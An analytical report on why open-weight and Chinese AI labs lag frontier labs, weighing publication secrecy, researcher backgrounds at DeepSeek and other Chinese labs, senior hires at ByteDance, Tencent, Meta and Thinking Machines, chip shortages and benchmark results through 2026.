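Mathematical results attract a lot of attention but reveal less about a lab's methods. The main example in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) is Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. Alpöge announced it in a tweet. Other mathematicians can check the counterexample without knowing anything about the model. Competitors learn that a model can do such work, but not how Anthropic trained it.

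A lab cannot sell a model without revealing that it is useful, and that knowledge may be worth a good deal to competitors even if the methods stay secret. The GPT-3 paper prompted DeepMind and Google to pursue large models of their own by showing that a model of that size was useful. OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the money, though OpenAI kept the method secret. Cottier's estimate of what a copier saves by using published settings is small by comparison, but it is based on pretraining in 2022 and may be too low for today's RL, where building tasks and graders is a larger part of the work.

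Open-weight developers publish reports on their methods, so a frontier lab can test one from DeepSeek or Moonshot, keep it if it works, and combine it with its own unpublished methods. This one-way sharing could lengthen the lag even if open-weight labs made discoveries as quickly as frontier labs. But open-weight labs also learn from one another's reports, so publishing speeds up their progress too.

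### Has secrecy lengthened the lag?

The lag mostly shrank as the frontier labs became more secretive, whereas it should have grown if published methods were a major help to followers. An open-weight equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in detail, took 26 months to appear. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed far less about later models, yet Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models took to close the gap fell from about 17 months to between five and six.

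GPT-3 is a poor baseline, however, because for most of that time Meta wasn't trying to copy it. Cloutier and colleagues' cases also all come from the period of secrecy, since OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers in the same month that it published the GPT-4 report. Their figures show followers catching up faster during this period, but can't show how fast they would have caught up if the labs had kept publishing.

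DeepMind's embargo provides a later test of the prediction, but the result is no clearer. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The increase fits the prediction, but one month is too small a difference to attribute to one company's policy, especially when a stricter definition of "level" adds two months to the same estimate.

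The length of the embargo is more informative. Suppose Google waits six months after releasing a model to publish the paper on its training. A follower with a four-month lag will match the model two months before the paper appears. It must therefore be learning what it needs from other sources, such as its own experiments, other labs' papers, new staff or the closed model's outputs. The paper could still help it with its next model.

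Since 2023, followers have also gained better public software, stronger open models to study and more closed models to distil. Any of these could have hidden a real slowdown caused by secrecy. The evidence counts against the idea that withholding papers is enough to keep followers a year or more behind, but it is consistent with a delay of a few months, which could be most of the present lag.

Frontier labs keep secrets from each other as well as from open-weight developers. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored within two ECI points of each other, while open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of eight points earlier in the year. The two companies may have made the same discoveries independently, which is easier with enough compute for many experiments, or employees who changed jobs may have carried some of the knowledge between them.

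## DeepSeek and other Chinese labs staffed by domestically trained researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic can easily hire each other's staff because both are headquartered in San Francisco. Chinese labs seem to employ far fewer people who have worked at either company. If some of these labs still come within a few months of the frontier with staff trained in China, then experience inside a frontier lab can't be essential for getting that close. DeepSeek is the best-documented case because its papers list every contributor, including data labellers.

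### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Amy Zegart is a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and Emerson Johnston was then a master's student at Stanford. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that records the institutions listed on an author's past papers. They found profiles for 211 people and at least one institution for 201, then used the dates of those affiliations to reconstruct each person's moves between countries.

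The pair added two later papers, on V3.2 and V4, in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, 2026).

| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| People named | 223 | 356 |
| People with a known institution | 201 | 271 |
| Careers only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any tie to a US institution | 49 | 80 |
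| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |
| Core team, named on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Core team with careers only at Chinese institutions | 14 of the 28 with data | 10 |

The number of contributors grew by 60% in a little over a year, while the share with careers only in China hardly changed. The core team is more international than the rest of the contributors. In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with US ties had spent just one year there.

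### Gaps and mistaken identities in the records

OpenAlex listed no institution for 85 of the 356 people in the update. The China-only share would be 65% if all 85 had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. The share is probably nearer the higher figure. In the 2025 data, the ten people with a profile but no institution averaged fewer than five publications, so they were probably junior researchers who hadn't had much time to work abroad.

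Some of the people named on DeepSeek's papers don't build models. The V3 report names 197 people, and DeepSeek lists 30 of them under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance. The share who trained domestically could be different among its engineers alone.

A more serious problem is that OpenAlex seems to have merged the records of people who share a name. The US institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. One member of the core team appears to have worked at Pharmaron, which does contract research for drug companies. Four contributors had apparently never studied or worked in China. Mistaken identity is a more likely explanation for most of these cases than a change of career, though some AI engineers come from medicine or chemistry. Merged records would give DeepSeek's staff foreign ties they never had,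 so the true China-only share may be higher than 53.5%.

The core team's figures also look unstable. Anyone named on all seven papers was named on the first five, so the two studies should be describing the same 31 people. Yet the number with careers only in China fell from 14 to 10. A few may have taken a post abroad in the meantime, but a change in OpenAlex's records is at least as likely.

Even perfect records of this kind would leave out much about where researchers gained their know-how. OpenAlex takes institutions from published papers, and frontier labs publish little, so an engineer could spend two years at OpenAI without OpenAlex recording it. The 2025 list has one entry for Google and none for OpenAI or Anthropic, which is weak evidence that few of DeepSeek's people came from frontier labs. Journalists would probably also have noticed such hires, as they did at Tencent. A year at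 an American university may have taught someone nothing about large training runs, while someone who has worked only in China may have worked at an American company's research lab in Beijing.

Of the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so the figure doesn't show how often Chinese researchers abroad return home. Surprisingly, nearly 30% appear to be somewhere else. Some may have left DeepSeek, and some may be other people with the same name.

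### Citations and the authors with US ties

The 80 contributors with ties to the US average 4,108 citations, and Johnston and Zegart call them the most accomplished group in the study. If DeepSeek's success depended mainly on them, the company would be a poor example of what domestic training can do.

The 2025 data cast some doubt on this. Eight of the 28 core members with known institutions (29%) had a US tie, compared with 24% of all contributors, so people with US ties were only slightly overrepresented on the team that worked on every paper. Their average citation count was also far above their median (2,200 against 565), so a few heavily cited people account for much of the average.

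Merged records would produce the same pattern even if US experience made no difference. If OpenAlex merges the records of a DeepSeek engineer and an American professor with the same name, the engineer appears to have both a US tie and the professor's citations. Age matters too, since people who have spent time abroad have often had longer careers and so more time to collect citations. Strong students are also more likely to get a place abroad, so their ability may explain both the US tie and the citations.

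Citations are a poor measure of skill at training models. The median citation count for DeepSeek's contributors more than doubled in about a year, and Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the rise to other researchers citing DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. They also looked up the 265 people named in the safety document for OpenAI's o1 and found a median of 338 citations, below the 501 of DeepSeek's core team. This supports their argument that DeepSeek's researchers were not novices, but few people would conclude from it that OpenAI's staff were worse at building models.

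### Learning by training larger models

DeepSeek's staff could also gain experience at DeepSeek itself, which trained a series of models, each with more compute than the last. The final column below is an estimate of that compute, calculated by multiplying the two columns before it.

| Model | Paper published | Parameters used per token | Pretraining tokens | Compute relative to the first model |
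|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 12 |

The first of these models was comparable in size to Meta's Llama 2 70B, which DeepSeek's engineers could study and which they used as a benchmark. Eleven months later, they reported training V3 without any irrecoverable loss spikes and without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. Meta's engineers had restarted training dozens of times for OPT-175B, but V3 also benefited from better hardware and more than two years of public advances in training methods. V4 had new stability problems, which the team worked around without understanding why its remedies worked.

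By the time V4 appeared, anyone on the core team had worked on at least four generations of models. People gain tacit knowledge through this kind of experience, and the team seems to have gained a lot of it in a little over two years, with few or no members from frontier labs. DeepSeek may also have learned from American models as well as from its own runs. When V4 came out, the White House's science office was accusing organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of large-scale distillation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

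### Students in core roles

Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in late April and early May 2026 with a group of American and British writers and researchers. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that a large proportion of the core contributors at all the labs were still students. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, offer no internships, and Google may keep interns away from the important work.

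According to Interconnected (2026), a blog by another member of the group, most of these students were in their mid-twenties, working on doctorates, and had not studied abroad. Their internships lasted one or two years, and the labs gave them the same access to data, chips and internal systems as permanent staff. Their professors were happy to send them because no university had enough chips for their ideas.

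The labs told the visitors that they didn't consider senior academics or industry veterans a good source of research talent. They said the field was too new for experience in neighbouring areas to count for much. Lambert similarly says that newcomers have less to unlearn, because the methods have changed so often, from mixture-of-experts models to reinforcement learning to agents.

If a doctoral student can do core work at a leading lab, the tacit knowledge involved can't take a decade to acquire. But these students join teams that already have working software, and like Collins's laser builders, they learn from colleagues who have done the work before, in this case training large models. Their success shows that a Chinese lab can pass on its know-how quickly, but a group of students working alone from published papers might not have been able to build such a model.

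Lambert found that every lab wanted more Nvidia chips and that the shortage limited everyone's progress. Some labs told the group that they used 60% of their chips for research, 20% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. Others put research at about half. When the group told researchers at one lab roughly how many chips OpenAI had per researcher, their "jaws literally dropped", according to Interconnected.

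This is only weak evidence against know-how as the main cause of the lag, because lab staff know how many chips they have but can't know which of OpenAI's methods they are missing. It is also easier to talk to a foreign visitor about American export controls than to admit inexperience. The large share of chips reserved for research is at most weak evidence of missing know-how. A lab that already knew the answers would need fewer experiments, but frontier labs also spend most of their compute on experiments.

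Reinforcement learning tasks were another weak point. Lambert had heard that American labs sometimes pay more than $10 million for a single training environment, a set of tasks with the software to run and grade them. Chinese labs told him that the quality of their local suppliers was relatively poor, so researchers spent much of their own time building environments. Both more money and knowing which tasks were worth building would help a Chinese lab here.

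Lambert calls the Chinese labs "perfect fast-followers", with plenty of people suited to problems that others have already shown can be solved. If he is right, these labs can get close to the frontier but may find it harder to pass it.

Lambert gathered all this from short visits and private conversations. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another person on the trip, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. An employee of one of the labs replied to Lambert's post and disputed his account of friendly relations among the labs. The employee wrote that the rivalry was real, but that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor.

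### Job adverts and pay

Epoch AI collected job adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba for *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). For technical jobs, the average minimum experience required was 1.6 years at the Chinese companies, compared with 5.5 years at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Part of this difference comes from how Wu and colleagues counted experience. They treated adverts aimed at students and new graduates as requiring none, and these made up nearly 20% of the Chinese labs' open engineering roles. Among adverts that specified a number of years, the Chinese average was 3.4 and the American average was still 5.5. This narrows the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1, which is still substantial.

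The Chinese labs' preference for beginners may have little to do with what the work requires. China's government presses universities to find jobs for their graduates through campus recruitment, and according to American equal employment guidance, screening applicants by years of experience can cause legal trouble. Adverts also don't show whom a company hires. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the firm "hires on ability, not experience", which agrees with what the visitors heard elsewhere.

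Pay may be another reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. DeepSeek pays its junior researchers 14 monthly salaries a year of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan each, or $100,000 to $200,000 in total. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. A Chinese lab paying what DeepSeek pays would struggle to attract someone from OpenAI but could easily compete for a new graduate in Beijing.

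Chinese companies will pay some researchers far more than junior ones. In April 2026 ByteDance hired Guo Daya, a member of DeepSeek's core team and a leading contributor to R1. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, cites a Chinese report that Guo's package could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. That would be at least 70 times a junior's pay at DeepSeek. ByteDance may have wanted Guo's knowledge or raw ability, or to keep a rival from having either.

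Moves like this also spread know-how between Chinese labs. Researchers told Lambert that changing employers was normal, and in Beijing another lab is often a short walk or taxi ride away. Wu and colleagues found that 63% of the job adverts listed Beijing, and 93% of those that gave a location were for Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai.

### Chinese researchers who stay in the United States

Many of the strongest Chinese-born researchers work for American institutions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up an older study of people with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. The older study randomly sampled 175 accepted papers and traced their 675 authors. Exactly 100 of them had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions in 2019.

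By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for US companies, more than half of them at seven big technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

This sample is better than the DeepSeek one for judging how many people return, because Sheehan and Zhuang chose the researchers before knowing where they would go. Their data suggest that few top researchers have taken know-how from the United States to China, but the sample is small, and most of these people were not at frontier labs in 2019. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports on a Stanford study of scientists in all fields, which found that the number moving back to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Both results can be true, because a small fraction of a large and growing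 group can still be many people.

A single returnee can also matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot, which has the best open-weight model of late 2026, is therefore not a purely domestic success. But the American experience Sheehan and Zhuang describe is university research, which Yang finished years before anyone trained a model like Kimi K3.

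Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best students are choosing to stay at home. If so, Chinese labs will have more talent to hire but fewer people who know from experience how American labs work.

### Senior returnees at ByteDance and Tencent

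Two of China's largest technology companies have hired people directly from frontier labs to lead their model research. If those people brought valuable know-how, their new employers' models should have improved.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recruited Wu Yonghui in February 2025 to run Seed, its main AI research team (Caixin Global, 2026). Wu had spent 17 years at Google and was a key researcher behind its Gemini models, according to Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*. A year after Wu joined, Seed released its 2.0 models. They ranked sixth in the world for text and third for images on a public ranking in which people vote for the answers they prefer, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026).

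A strong ranking on one day doesn't show how much Wu contributed. ByteDance was also spending heavily, and by May 2026 was reportedly considering $70 billion in capital spending for the year. In December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, one of Seed's managers, said there was still a fairly obvious gap between ByteDance and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The remark appears in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), a Chinese report of the first public strategy talk by Seed's management.

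Some of Seed's leaders rose from within ByteDance. Zeng Yan, born in 1997, joined the company through campus recruitment in 2021 and later ran pretraining for its Seedance video model. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* reported in November 2026 that Zeng was rising as Zhou Chang, a senior outside hire, left, and presented this as a victory for home-grown staff.

Tencent's case allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. Yao Shunyu joined OpenAI in June 2024, straight after a doctorate, and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, at 28 (dates from Caixin Global, 2026). Tencent began training a new model, Hy3 Preview, at the end of January and rebuilt its pretraining and reinforcement learning systems in February. Longport's *Tencent Hy3 Preview Launches, Report Card Released After Yao Shunyu's Join* reports that the model launched less than three months after training began.

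In April, Tencent replaced DeepSeek's model with its own Hy3 Preview in its chatbot, Yuanbao (Caixin Global, 2026). Tencent (2026) said in July that the finished Hy3 performed as well as leading models two to five times its size. Outsiders have less evidence than usual to check this claim because Tencent had chosen to move away from public leaderboards. Still, Tencent has probably made progress, since it trusts its own model enough to stop using a competitor's.

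Know-how that Yao brought from OpenAI could explain the quick improvement. But Yao also ran both the language-model and infrastructure departments, and a new manager with the power to rebuild everything might have achieved much the same without any secrets from OpenAI. Tencent does seem to value OpenAI experience, since it chose another former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, to lead its work on models that handle images as well as text (Cheng, in *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*).

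Neither company has clearly overtaken the Chinese labs that lack such hires. Moonshot had the leading open-weight model in Raschka's December 2026 comparison, and Lambert found that researchers respected DeepSeek's research most. They feared ByteDance most as a competitor, but its large budget and popular chatbot could explain that fear just as well as Wu's arrival could. Returnees from frontier labs may help a lab catch up with its Chinese rivals, but there is little sign so far that they help it move ahead of them.

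### Limits on travel and technology exports

Chinese officials have started treating the country's AI staff as holders of valuable knowledge. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to travel abroad. Beijing had long restricted travel by academics and executives at state-owned companies, but Fortune (2026) noted that extending the rules to private AI firms was new. It was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role.

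China tightened its travel rules during the year. In September it announced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave the country, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The Bloomberg report also relied on unnamed sources.

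Other measures restrict the transfer of know-how. Since 1 July, China has limited companies' ability to send technical staff abroad or give technical guidance across borders when the work involves technology that it bans from export (Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models and computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had by then completed a registration that lets them keep releasing open models.

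Officials would have less reason to do this if Chinese labs only repeated what anyone could read in American papers. But the officials may be mistaken, or they may have other aims. They also worried about losing whole companies, especially after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. They later forced Meta to undo the deal.

Travel limits could also reduce the flow of know-how into China. An OpenAI researcher considering a return to China now has to think about whether they will be able to leave again. Bloomberg's September report suggests that people already in China may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving.

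### Public know-how, or know-how built in China

The success of domestically trained staff has two plausible explanations. Most of what a lab needs to know may already be public, so that any capable team with enough chips can use it. Alternatively, Chinese labs may have developed their own private and tacit know-how in parallel with American labs.

Later entrants to the Chinese market support the first explanation. In November 2025 Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese companies had started work on their own foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took just six months to roughly match the best open-weight models. Meituan, best known for delivering food, has trained a 560-billion-parameter model. These companies are unlikely to have acquired years of private know-how in six months, but they could learn from DeepSeek's reports and weights and hire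 people from older Chinese labs.

DeepSeek fits the second explanation better. It kept a stable core of contributors through several model generations, spent its compute on its own experiments, and found fixes that had not appeared in any American paper. Chinese labs may also have made some discoveries first. In October 2025, researchers at ByteDance released Ouro, a model that passes its signals through the same layers several times to get more out of a given number of parameters. Almost a year later, according to 邓 and 张, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was reported to use a similar design. If the reports are right, OpenAI either learned from ByteDance's publication or had the same idea independently.

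Zhu's reasons for not distilling other companies' models also suggest that some know-how comes only with practice. Zhu said that adding a few trillion tokens of distilled data raises a model's scores quickly, but the team doesn't know how the data was made and can't easily tell whether its own pretraining was any good. A lab that distills gets a better model but not the method and experience needed to build the next one. Zhu was defending ByteDance's own policy and so isn't a neutral source, but the argument matches how DeepSeek's staff seem to have learned.

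Both explanations are probably right about different labs. DeepSeek developed much of its know-how by training one model after another, then published a large part of it, which helped companies like Meituan and Xiaomi. A better test would be a well-funded lab outside the US and China, with no staff from American or Chinese labs. If it came within a few months of the frontier using only public papers and software, little essential know-how could still be tacit. Chinese newcomers can't provide that test because they can hire from DeepSeek.

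Neither explanation has been shown to account for the last few months of the lag. DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown that a lab can get that close with few people from the frontier labs, but methods known only to those labs could still explain the remaining gap. The Chinese researchers who spoke to Lambert blamed their shortage of chips, and a lab short of chips would also be slower to discover those methods for itself.

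## Meta and Thinking Machines, two labs built with hired veterans

ByteDance and Tencent each put one or two people from frontier labs in charge of a large existing staff. Two American labs, Meta and Thinking Machines, have relied on such people far more heavily. Meta hired about two dozen researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many of them in the summer of 2025. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. Meta could give its recruits far more compute than a start-up like Thinking Machines could afford, so comparing the two may show whether experienced people can carry know-how to a new employer, and how much compute they need to use it.

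### Whom Meta hired

Meta's Llama models, ending with Llama 4 in April 2025, had a middling reception from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta already owned a great many chips, so compute alone had not been enough.

That summer the company set up a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began recruiting. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, a dataset that software compiled from press reports, lists 50 moves between seven large AI labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 26 were to Meta, including 14 from OpenAI and 10 from Google DeepMind. Meta probably hired more than 26, because reporters tend to cover well-known people. Just over half of the 50 moves happened in June and July 2025. One of the recruits from OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, became the new unit's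 chief scientist.

Alexandr Wang, who runs the unit, came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* (2026) puts the cost of bringing Wang over at $14.3 billion, but that money bought Meta a large stake in Scale AI, so it isn't a measure of his pay. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman runs a rival lab, and his account of offers is weak evidence of what people accepted, though Meta's hiring did put pressure on other labs. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) cites an engineer at Google DeepMind who said Google had raised some people's pay while Meta was making aggressive counteroffers.

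Not everyone stayed. Several of the prized recruits soon left again, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

### How Meta arrived at its tenfold saving

Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, on 8 April 2026. The company had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods, changing the model's structure, the optimiser and how it selected data. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

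The claim covers pretraining only. Meta's engineers trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to the results, and compared the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A simple law of this kind is

L = E + k/C^a

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. If the old and new recipes have the same E and a and differ only in k, then

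old compute / new compute = (old k / new k)^(1/a)

If a is 0.15, a new recipe that lowers the removable part of the loss by 29% at equal compute would need about a tenth of the compute to match the old one. If the true reduction were 25%, it would need about a seventh. A small error in the fitted curve therefore changes the estimated saving a lot. The saving could also shrink or grow at full size if the two curves have different slopes.

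A tenfold gain also has to be compared with progress across the field. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 2.8-fold in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and a tenfold fall would take about 27 months. So if Llama 4's recipe was 15 months behind the best methods of its day, Meta could have gained a factor of ten by catching up and then keeping pace for a year, without discovering anything new. Epoch's estimate comes from models released up to 2023. If progress has been faster since, a shorter lag would be enough to explain the gain.

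Meta's second claim, which does not depend on Llama 4, is that the new recipe is significantly more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". If this is right, Meta had a better recipe than those behind the best open-weight models, which would be good evidence that its recruits brought or developed unpublished know-how. The frontier labs don't release their base models, so the comparison wouldn't show that Meta was ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

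Outsiders can't check either claim. *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, lists the model's size, structure, training data and methods as undisclosed. VentureBeat also muddled the first claim by attributing the saving in compute to "thought compression". Meta uses that phrase for an effect during reinforcement learning, when a penalty on long answers taught the model to solve problems with less text.

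Meta also reports that reinforcement learning now gives it "smooth, predictable gains". In its tests, accuracy on the training tasks rose by a similar amount each time the number of training steps doubled. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, which suggests that the model was learning to solve new problems as well as becoming more consistent at those it could already solve. Recruits from OpenAI would have known how to run such training, but by then so did many others. The six published fixes for unstable runs had all been public for at least six months, and Meta researchers had helped write the ScaleRL study.

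### Meta's rank, from April to November

Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index when it came out, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). It was weaker at working with tools. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work on office tasks, The Decoder reports 1,427 points for Muse Spark and 1,676 for GPT-5.4. On the usual scale for such ratings, Muse Spark would win about one in five comparisons with GPT-5.4.

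Meta then released a new version every month or two.

| Tested | Meta | Thinking Machines | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, 52 | None yet | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | Inkling, 41 | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| Late October to early November 2026 | Muse Wonder, 44 | Inkling 2 Small, 31 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

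Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between these dates, so scores can be compared only within a row. The original Muse Spark scored 43 on July's version instead of 52, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that Meta gained eight points in three months.

By August, Google's strongest released model ranked behind Meta's. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that it also trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and one or two Chinese labs. That model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, because Google had missed several deadlines for a larger one. In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, third behind two Claude models (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026), although only Meta's partners could use the version that scored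 this well. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reported that the stronger version scored 56, two points behind the leader and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Google was ahead of Meta again on this version. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

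Meta may have trained its models for the public tests more than its rivals did. But the new index also contains much harder scientific and coding tasks, which may be where Meta is weakest. Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell further behind the leader, from three points on the old tests to 12 on the new ones.

### Labs that reached the same level without the hires

Meta's experience favours the know-how explanation. The company had plenty of compute but a weak model before it hired many experienced people, and it had a competitive model within a year.

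But other labs reached the same level at the same time without such recruits. In late April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52, the same as Muse Spark, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By mid-July, six labs, including Meta, had a model above 50, up from two in early June (Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026)). Meta's recovery therefore doesn't prove that its recruits brought secrets. The Chinese labs reached this level with public methods, their own experiments and perhaps distillation, and Meta's earlier staff might have done the same under better management.

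Meta also bought data. Over 1,000 physicians helped it prepare training material on health. Fortune (2026), citing an internal memo, reported that a separate unit was building "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Meta bought a stake in a data supplier, reorganised its research and hired two dozen veterans in the same few months, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of these changes.

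The hires probably saved Meta time. Nine months is short for replacing an entire pretraining recipe, and people who had seen a better one would have known which experiments to skip. But despite that speed, Meta hasn't pulled away in the rankings since April from Moonshot, which has far fewer chips.

### Inkling, the start-up's first model

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, leads Thinking Machines. Its co-founders included other senior OpenAI researchers, and the encyclopedia article *Thinking Machines Lab* lists Alec Radford, a former lead researcher at OpenAI, among its advisers. In 2025 it raised $2 billion, a record for a first funding round, at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Meta paid seven times what Thinking Machines raised in that round for its stake in Scale AI alone. By November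 2025 the start-up was reportedly looking for another $5 billion (Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*), and it later partnered with Nvidia.

Thinking Machines released its first full model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and let anyone download the weights. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

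Inkling scored 41 on that month's Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). That made it the best American open-weight model, three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by 19 points and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by ten. A day later, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored 57.

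The gap varied considerably by skill. Raschka compares scores that Thinking Machines published for Inkling and GLM-5.2, which use almost the same number of parameters per token. Inkling was better at following detailed instructions (79.8 against 73.3) and recalling facts (43.9 against 38.1). GLM-5.2 was much better at carrying out tasks in a computer terminal (82.7 against 63.8). Raschka warns that the companies ran some of these tests under different conditions, but that alone can't explain a 19-point gap.

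Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) likewise calls the model "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and presents it as a base for customers to adapt. The company sells a service, Tinker, for adapting it. A lab with that business has less reason to pursue the top score, although Thinking Machines would presumably have been glad to match GLM-5.2.

Inkling looks better beside Meta's first attempt, the original Muse Spark, which scored 43 on July's index, only two points more. Meta took nine months to rebuild its methods. Thinking Machines took 17 months from its founding, but it started without data centres, training software or datasets. According to its *Training Data Documentation*, it began gathering datasets only in 2025.

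### Whether less compute explains the gap

Inkling trailed the best Chinese models even though its final training run was large. Its pretraining compute, estimated as parameters used per token times tokens, was 14% higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and more than four times that of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yet V4-Flash scored 40 in July, one point less than Inkling. Some of Inkling's extra compute went to training on images, audio and video, which helps little on an index made up mostly of text tasks.

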